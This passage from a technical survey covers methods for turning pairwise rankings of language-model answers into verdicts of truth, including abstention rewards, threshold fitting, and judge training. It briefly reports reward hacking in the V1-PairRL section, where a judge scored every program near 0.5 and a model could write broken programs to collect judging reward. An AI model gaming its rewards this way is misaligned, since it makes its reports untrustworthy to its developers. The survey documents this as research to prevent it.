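The model learned more from pairs that included a right answer, when these were available. On the puzzle, training on them raised accuracy to as much as 80.5%, compared with at most 62.7% for pairs of wrong answers. Mixing both kinds of pair improved calibration the most on average, by 0.107 over three tasks.

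### Training one model to solve and compare

Singh and colleagues, who developed the V1-Infer tournament, also trained a model simultaneously to write programs and to judge pairs of them. In this method, V1-PairRL, the model writes four programs for each problem and then uses four more calls to judge pairs of them. As in V1-Infer, it scores both programs in a pair, and the researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

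The reward for judging depends on whether each program passes its tests, not on which of the two is better. A score earns a reward only if it is within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is then 1 minus the distance from the true value, averaged over the two programs. If the first program is correct and the second is wrong, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 earn 0.9. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 put the programs in the right order but earn nothing. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this reward can change when we add a constant to both scores, so the model sees the programs in pairs but has to learn whether each one is correct.

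Singh and colleagues compared V1-PairRL with two other ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each with eight calls per problem. One trained the model to write programs and judge them one at a time, and the other trained it only to write them. When the models chose among 16 of their own programs, V1-PairRL solved 53.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench-v5, and the model trained to judge programs one at a time solved 47.4%. V1-PairRL led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench-v6 and 7.3 points on CodeContests. It reached 53.9% with 32 comparisons, twice as many calls as rating each of the 16 programs once, so some of the gain may come from the extra judging.

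That can't explain why V1-PairRL also wrote better programs on the first attempt. On CodeContests, it scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the model trained only to write programs, and about 6 points higher than the model trained to judge single programs. On the two LiveCodeBench sets, it beat the model trained only to write programs by just under 3 points.

Without the 0.2 limit, the judge learned to give every program a score of about 0.5, which is never very wrong but doesn't show which program is correct. The limit prevents this by giving no reward for a score of 0.5, but it also makes the judge overstate its confidence. When the judge is 60% sure that a program is correct, it earns an average reward of 0.6 for a score of 1 and nothing for a score of 0.6. The best strategy is therefore to give only scores of 0 and 1, so we shouldn't read the scores as probabilities.

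Singh and colleagues also left pairs of two wrong programs out of the judge's training, because the model could write empty or obviously broken programs, score them near 0 and collect the full reward for judging.

V1-PairRL trains its judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, which may lead the judge to accept too many wrong programs on hard problems. At least half of the programs in training are correct, while almost all of the programs for a hard problem may be wrong. When most programs are wrong, the judge needs a higher threshold for accepting one, but it is never trained to reject both programs in a pair.

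### Comparing answers to different questions

Comparisons between questions might determine the constants that comparisons within a question can't. In the earlier example, we could add a label that ranks the true answer to question 1 above the higher-scoring false answer to question 2. Their scores are 2 and 4, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives this result a probability of only 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. Lowering both scores for question 2 by 3 reduces this loss to 0.31 without changing the loss for any other pair. With enough comparisons to link all the questions, only one constant remains for the whole set. A single threshold can then work for every question, though we still have to find it.

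Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend such comparisons for a different reason. Two answers from the same model to the same question are often about equally good, which makes them hard to label. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality, so their labels should contain fewer mistakes. In one of their calculations, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

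The researchers tested this with six language models and two sets of requests, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled 40,000 pairs in place of human annotators. Reward models trained on pairs of answers to different requests were better at choosing among many answers to a new request than those trained on pairs of answers to the same request. The advantage was large when the answers to each request were similar in quality, and mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

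The experiments don't show that the method gives scores with a common threshold for truth. Sun and colleagues tested only choices among answers to one request, where the constant doesn't affect the choice, and the labels weren't about truth. The labels also came from a simulated annotator. If its developers trained it only on pairs of answers to the same request, the constants in its scores are arbitrary, and its labels would carry them into the method's scores.

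Real judges can introduce a similar error when they compare answers to different questions, because their offsets for those questions don't cancel. Comparing across questions helps only if the larger differences in quality make up for this extra noise. Sun and colleagues mention another method, by Yin and colleagues, that compares answers to similar questions as well as identical ones, which might reduce the offsets.

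Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on single answers instead of pairs, to predict whether each had won or lost its comparison. It did better than the Bradley–Terry model when many labels were wrong, and worse when fewer than 10% were. Adding a constant to the classifier's scores does change its loss, but the scores still aren't absolute judgements of truth, because the classifier learns to predict whether an answer won. In question 2, for example, one of the false answers is labelled "won".

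### Rewarding the more honest of two samples

A short online post, *Can we train models to be honest without any examples of dishonesty?*, proposes using relative judgements because nobody has to know whether a particular answer is honest. Developers would write two nearly identical prompts, one with a small hint encouraging dishonesty. They would run the model on one prompt, pretend that the other had produced the same output, and reward the version that is more likely to be honest. The rewards should cancel if both versions are honest or both are dishonest, and should usually favour the honest version if only one is. The post does not yet give a formula for the reward or report any experiments.

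The rewards cancel only if nothing else affects them. In a simpler version of the idea, a judge compares two different answers and gives +1 to the one that seems more honest and −1 to the other. When both are equally honest, a fair judge gives each an average of 0. But if the judge picks the more assertive one 60% of the time, assertive answers average 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the model learns to sound assertive. The post avoids this problem by using a single output for both prompts, which keeps the style the same, but its method relies on the hint having the intended effect.

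Even with perfect cancellation, the method can't correct a lie that the model tells with or without the hint, because both versions are equally dishonest and the reward is zero. It also can't correct an honest mistake, because a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is being honest when it says so.

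## Turning a ranking into a verdict on one answer

We can use a ranking to judge whether one answer is true only if we also know where on the scale "false" ends and "true" begins. If we know only that one hill is 50 metres higher than another, we can't tell whether either is above sea level. More comparisons between answers don't help, because adding a constant to every answer's score leaves every comparison the same.

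At least five methods can set the zero point. A judge can pick the best answer by comparison and then assess it alone, compare each answer with a fixed alternative such as "I don't know", or score two answers side by side and keep both scores. Developers can also fit a threshold to answers they have already checked, or train a model to judge single answers.

### Choosing first, then judging the winner

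Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested the first approach with Google's PaLM-2. The model generated four answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and the researchers removed duplicates. They then asked PaLM-2 either to choose from a lettered list of its answers or to judge whether a single answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". They used the probability of the chosen letter, or of "yes", as the model's confidence. To label answers as truthful or not, they used a version of GPT-3 that predicts human ratings with 90% to 95% accuracy.

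The probability of a letter means different things for different questions. Suppose the listed answers for Australia's capital are "Canberra", "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" and "Sydney", and the model gives them 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05. The two true answers split the probability, so the top answer gets only 0.48. For Burkina Faso, suppose the model lists three wrong cities and gives Bobo-Dioulasso 0.60, Koudougou 0.30 and Banfora 0.10. Bobo-Dioulasso, which is false, then scores higher than "Canberra", which is true.

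Adding "none of the above" to the list helps with both problems. Its probability should be low if one or more of the listed answers seem true, and high if they all seem false. For example, its probability might be 0.02 for Australia and 0.50 for Burkina Faso. Ren and colleagues still had the model pick one of its own answers, but they treated a high probability for "none of the above" as a sign that the pick was wrong.

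The hybrid method takes the winner from the list, discards its letter probability and asks the yes/no question about that answer alone. The final score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "none of the above". Canberra scores 0.88 if those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02, and Bobo-Dioulasso scores 0.10 if they are 0.60 and 0.50. The table shows how often each method picked a truthful answer and how well its confidence separated truthful picks from false ones.

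| Method | PaLM-2: truthful | PaLM-2: AUROC | GPT-3: truthful | GPT-3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from the list | 58.3% | 0.532 | 72.2% | 0.480 |
| Choose, with "none of the above" as the confidence score | 58.1% | 0.726 | – | – |
| Judge each answer alone | 59.1% | 0.738 | 67.8% | 0.485 |
| Judge each answer with the others in view | 59.0% | 0.688 | 68.5% | 0.514 |
| Hybrid without "none of the above" | 58.3% | 0.738 | 72.2% | 0.517 |
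| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | – | – |

PaLM-2 picked truthful answers about equally often by choosing from the list and by judging each answer alone. But when it chose from the list, the letter probabilities barely predicted which of its picks were truthful. Adding a "None of the above" option corrected most of this problem, and the full hybrid predicted truthfulness slightly better. The hybrid was also slightly better at this than judging each answer alone, though it picked slightly fewer truthful answers. It needs only two calls to the model to judge four answers, instead of four.

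The results for GPT-3 were different. Choosing from the list found truthful answers to about 36 more questions than judging each answer alone, but no confidence score was much better than chance. The hybrid could therefore improve GPT-3's answers but couldn't identify the ones to withhold. OpenAI's service revealed only the five most likely next words, so the researchers couldn't measure "none of the above". PaLM-2's confidence scores were also close to chance on summaries of Reddit posts, with no AUROC above 0.56. The labels for these summaries came from a reward model that predicts human ratings with only 71% accuracy, so the results may understate PaLM-2's ability.

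The second step, judging the winner on its own, helps most when it makes different mistakes from the comparison. In the earlier example, each of the 16 false answers had a 10% chance of passing the threshold, and the highest-scoring one passed 81% of the time. If a comparison picks the winner and its errors are independent of the single judgement's, the winner passes only 10% of the time. When one model does both steps, the real figure is probably in between, because a misconception that helps an answer win can also make it seem true when judged alone. PREPAIR reverses the order, assessing answers separately before comparing them, so it ends with a winner rather than a verdict on one answer.

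### Comparing with a fixed alternative

Ranking a reference option alongside the answers sets a zero point. Suppose Canberra scores 2, Sydney 1 and "I don't know", the reference, 1.5. The judge accepts only Canberra, because it is the only answer that scores above the reference. Adding 100 to every score also moves the reference to 101.5, so the verdicts stay the same.

The reference can also be an answer of known quality. A teacher might keep an essay that barely deserves a pass and fail every essay that is worse. This is less useful for judging truth, because if we already have a true answer to the question, we hardly need the comparison, and if we use a true answer to another question, the two questions' offsets no longer cancel.

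Comparing the answer with an event of known probability avoids both problems. We can ask whether Canberra is more likely to be the capital of Australia than a coin is to land heads, which sets the threshold at 50%. For a threshold of 75%, we can replace the coin toss with drawing a red ball from a bag in which three of the four balls are red. The judge needs no labelled answers but must be able to compare its confidence with a stated probability.

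Small models are bad at using stated probabilities. Moon also gave each of the twelve small models from the abstention tests one of its own answers, the probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold. The model then had to either give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46, but raising the threshold still hardly changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

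Models that can abstain have their own confidence threshold for answering, which may differ from the one the user wants. Kumaran and colleagues estimate it by measuring a model's confidence when it has to answer, then letting it abstain on the same questions. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Moon reports that in the same study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. The questions had four options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being right, and GPT-4o should have answered all of them.

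"None of the above" is another reference option, though the models Kadavath and colleagues tested chose it too rarely. It is particularly useful when several options are true. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each, on subjects such as law, biomedicine and news. The best of 27 models chose exactly the right set for only 41.8% of the questions, and most models selected too few options.

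Much of the difficulty lay in deciding how many options to accept. Giving three of the models the number of correct options for each question raised their average score from 33% to 54%. With that number, a model can turn a ranking into verdicts by accepting that many options from the top. Giving the models only the average number of correct options across all the questions lowered the score to 27%.

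Xu and colleagues also designed a method, Choice Funnel, for when nobody knows the number:

1. The model picks the most likely option, which the program accepts and removes from the list.
2. The program adds "none of the above" to the list, and the model picks again.
3. This continues until "none of the above" wins or one option gets so much of the probability that it is probably the last correct one left.

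Qwen2.5-14B found the exact set for 27.8% of the questions this way. It found the set for 25.6% when asked a separate yes/no question about every option, which took more than twice as many calls. With a fixed threshold on the letter probabilities, it found the set for 6.3%. Choice Funnel always accepts its first pick, which is safe only because every question has a correct option. To judge answers that might all be false, the list would need to include "none of the above" from the start.

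### Putting a price on "I don't know"

Rewards can determine how an answer compares with abstaining. Suppose a true answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a false answer loses k. If the answer has a probability p of being true, the expected reward for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = (1 + k)p − k

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, when p is greater than k/(1 + k), the threshold given earlier for penalties. The threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3, but it is easy to make a mistake when converting between penalties and thresholds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but that penalty produces a threshold of only 67%.

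In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with k = 1 using GRPO, which compares each reward with its group's average. When some responses are abstentions, the model can learn even from a group with no right answer. If two of eight responses are "I don't know" and six are wrong, the average reward is −0.75. Each abstention then scores 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below, so the model learns to abstain. If two responses are right and six are abstentions, each right answer scores 0.75 above average and each abstention 0.25 below, so the model learns to answer.

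The researchers tested the method on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. When they gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, the model got 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three rewards abstained 84.5% of the time.

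The experiments also included other rewards for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, a reward of a for abstaining gives a threshold of (1 + a)/2. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 68% |
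| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 76% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1. About 63% of the answers lost in this second step were right, as we would expect when the threshold moves from 50% to 75%. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance. But they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0, so this result was likely from the start. A hospital that considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer might prefer a reward of 0.5.

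### One model for many thresholds

A model trained with one penalty learns one threshold, so users with different needs would have to train separate models unless a single model can follow a threshold stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt to train such a model, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the step in standard GRPO that divides the rewards by their standard deviation after subtracting their average.

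The group with two abstentions and six wrong answers shows the problem. With a penalty of 1, subtracting the average reward gives +0.75 for an abstention and −0.25 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, the values are +6.75 and −2.25. But the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so dividing by it gives +1.73 and −0.58 in both cases. The model therefore gets the same training signal whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with at least one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

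They left out the division, which let the size of the penalty affect training, but very large penalties made training unstable. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, multiplying them all by the same number so that the threshold didn't change. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

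The model therefore followed the direction of the threshold but missed the highest target by nine points. It did much worse on questions it could rarely answer correctly. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter version answered only 8.3% correctly when it had to answer everything. When it was allowed to abstain, it still scored lower than it would have by abstaining every time. It had been trained on maths problems and questions that require combining several facts.

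Terven and colleagues had less success with similar training. Their version also left out the division by the standard deviation, but it used the scaled-down rewards from the beginning, giving 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, where t is the threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions the model answered fell by only 2 percentage points. The rewards may be part of the explanation, because He and colleagues had similar trouble when they used them throughout. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000.

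A model can learn a threshold from its training prompts without learning to apply thresholds in general. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. With four thresholds in training, the model answered more questions at the lower threshold, as it should. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 5% to about 93%.

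Instead of following a threshold, a model can learn to state its confidence, which gives a verdict for every threshold at once. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) builds rewards for this by adding up abstention rewards. A model that states a confidence of c receives the rewards for answering at every threshold t below c and for abstaining at every threshold above it. The designer chooses a weight w(t) for each threshold:

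reward if right = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

reward if wrong = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these become 2c − c² and −c², which is the Brier score written as a reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being true, the expected reward is 1.4c − c². This is highest at c = 0.7, so the model does best by stating its real confidence.

### Scoring two answers together

A judge can also see two answers together and score each one separately. Unlike a plain choice, this lets both answers score low or both score high. *MENLO* tested this with eight judge models, which rated responses from 1 to 5. The ratings mainly measured how native-like the language was, though one of the four criteria included factual correctness.

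The table shows how well four of the judges matched human ratings. The measure, macro-F1, averages each judge's performance over the five grades. To do well on a grade, a judge must find most of the responses that deserve it and rarely give it to other responses. A perfect judge scores 100.

| Judge | One response | One response, with three graded examples | Two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 31.2 | 35.5 |
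| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

Seeing a second, ungraded response helped every judge, and it helped more than seeing three graded examples did. Detailed descriptions of the five grades improved ratings by 4.3 points on average when judges saw one response, but by only about 1 point when they saw two. This suggests that the second response and the descriptions both help a judge use the scale consistently.

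The human annotators also saw both responses and rated them together, so a judge who sees the same pair has an advantage in predicting their ratings. This may explain some of the gain. Even with this advantage, no judge in the table reached 40.

The main risk is that an answer's score will depend on the answer it is paired with. "Sydney" might get a higher score next to "Paris" than next to "Canberra", though it is equally false both times. This may be why scoring documents in a list often gave worse scores in the study by Godfrey and colleagues. Pairing each answer with several others and averaging its scores would reduce the effect of one unusual pairing, but if all the other answers are bad, the average will still be too high.

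### Fitting a threshold to checked answers

If someone has checked a few hundred of a model's answers, they can find the zero point directly. Terven and colleagues did this for P(True) with 500 checked answers from Qwen3-14B. They started with z, the natural logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false", and fitted two numbers, a and b, in the formula

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

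The number a stretches or shrinks the scale, and b moves its zero point. If a is positive, neither changes the order of the answers, so the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.779 both before and after fitting, but the verdicts changed a lot.

The table shows the averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. At threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. The last method uses a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to judge whether an answer is right, and then fits a and b in the same way. All the labels came from TriviaQA, so the results on Natural Questions (NQ) show how the methods do on questions from a different dataset.

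| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ: answered | NQ: wrong, of those answered | NQ: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) as it is | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), fitted | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, fitted | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Fitting raised P(True)'s score on TriviaQA above that of always abstaining. On NQ, P(True) still scored lower than always abstaining. With a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the answers the system gives should be right, but only 37% were.

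A threshold can fail on new questions even if the judge's impressions are as good as before. In the earlier bell-curve example, a judge who wants to be 75% sure needs an impression of 1.6 if half of all answers are true, but 2.7 if only a quarter are. Someone who knows the new share of true answers can correct the threshold without checking more answers, but only if nothing else has changed. On NQ, the AUROC of P(True) also fell to 0.648, so moving the threshold couldn't have solved the whole problem.

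Moon found that moving a threshold from easier to harder questions did more damage than the reverse. A threshold of 0.75 fitted on TriviaQA let through 29% of answers to PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects, and the result was worse than always abstaining. Fitting on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system too cautious, so it withheld some right answers. If a developer can't get labels for the questions users will ask, it is probably safer to fit the threshold on harder questions than on easier ones.

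The number of labels matters too. Moon scored one model with a threshold of 0.75, giving 1 point for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The average score was −0.887 with unadjusted P(True), −0.042 after fitting with 100 labels, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540. The first 200 labels brought nearly all the gain.

Wrong labels also move the zero point. Terven and colleagues marked answers automatically by checking whether they matched a list of accepted answers. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 that were right in meaning but had been marked wrong. They chose the sample to include different kinds of cases, so this isn't the overall error rate. But labels with many such mistakes would make a fitted threshold too strict.

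### Training a judge of single answers

Unlike moving a threshold, training the judge can make its scores better at separating true answers from false ones. Terven and colleagues' selector raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852 on TriviaQA and from 0.648 to 0.787 on NQ. To check that the gain didn't come simply from having more labels, they also used the 8,000 labels to fit a formula to the original P(True) scores, but this hardly changed the results. Training the selector took about 40 minutes per run, compared with 2 hours for a model that decides for itself when to abstain.

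In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to judge their own solutions to maths problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to a problem, and a program marked each solution by comparing its final answer with the known answer. The model then saw one solution at a time and earned a reward for correctly judging whether it was right. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, because a model that sees mostly wrong ones can do well by rejecting everything.

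The judges were tested on solutions written by another model. The table shows how often each judge gave the correct verdict, and how often the original model and a model trained only to solve problems did.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

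Training to judge helped the smallest model most. For the largest, training to solve problems worked almost as well, so the advantage of training to judge may be even smaller in bigger models, which the researchers didn't test. The models also learned something about solving problems from being trained to judge. The 7B model trained only to judge solved 38.4% of the problems in six maths tests, while the one trained to solve problems solved 38.9%. The judge's solutions were about a quarter as long.

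Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions gives the judge a threshold that suits an even mix. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, 70% of those it accepts are right. But if only 10 of 100 answers are right, it accepts 7 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so only 21% of those it accepts are right. Chen and colleagues also left out problems for which all the solutions were wrong, so the judge was never trained on the hardest cases. Fitting a threshold after training, as Terven and colleagues did, can correct for the mix if the checked answers used to fit it resemble the ones the judge will see.

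### Costs, labels and typical failures

The table compares the five approaches for a system that has already written its answers. "Calls" are the extra model calls needed to judge them.

| Approach | Calls | Labelled answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, then judge the winner | Two per question | None for the scores, some for a threshold | The same misconception affects both steps |
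| Compare with a reference option | One per question, or none if the model learns to abstain | None in a prompt, often thousands in training | The model picks the reference too rarely, or ignores the stated threshold |
| Score two answers together | One per pair | None for the scores, some for a threshold | The score depends on the other answer |
| Fit a threshold | One per answer | A few hundred | The questions change |
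| Train a judge | One per answer, plus training | Thousands | The mix of true and false answers differs from the training data |

Developers can combine these approaches, but they still need to fit a threshold to turn a hybrid score such as 0.88 into a verdict. To fit it, they should check answers that won earlier comparisons rather than a random sample of everything the model wrote. False answers that win a comparison tend to be more convincing than other false answers, so a threshold fitted to a random sample would probably accept too many of them.
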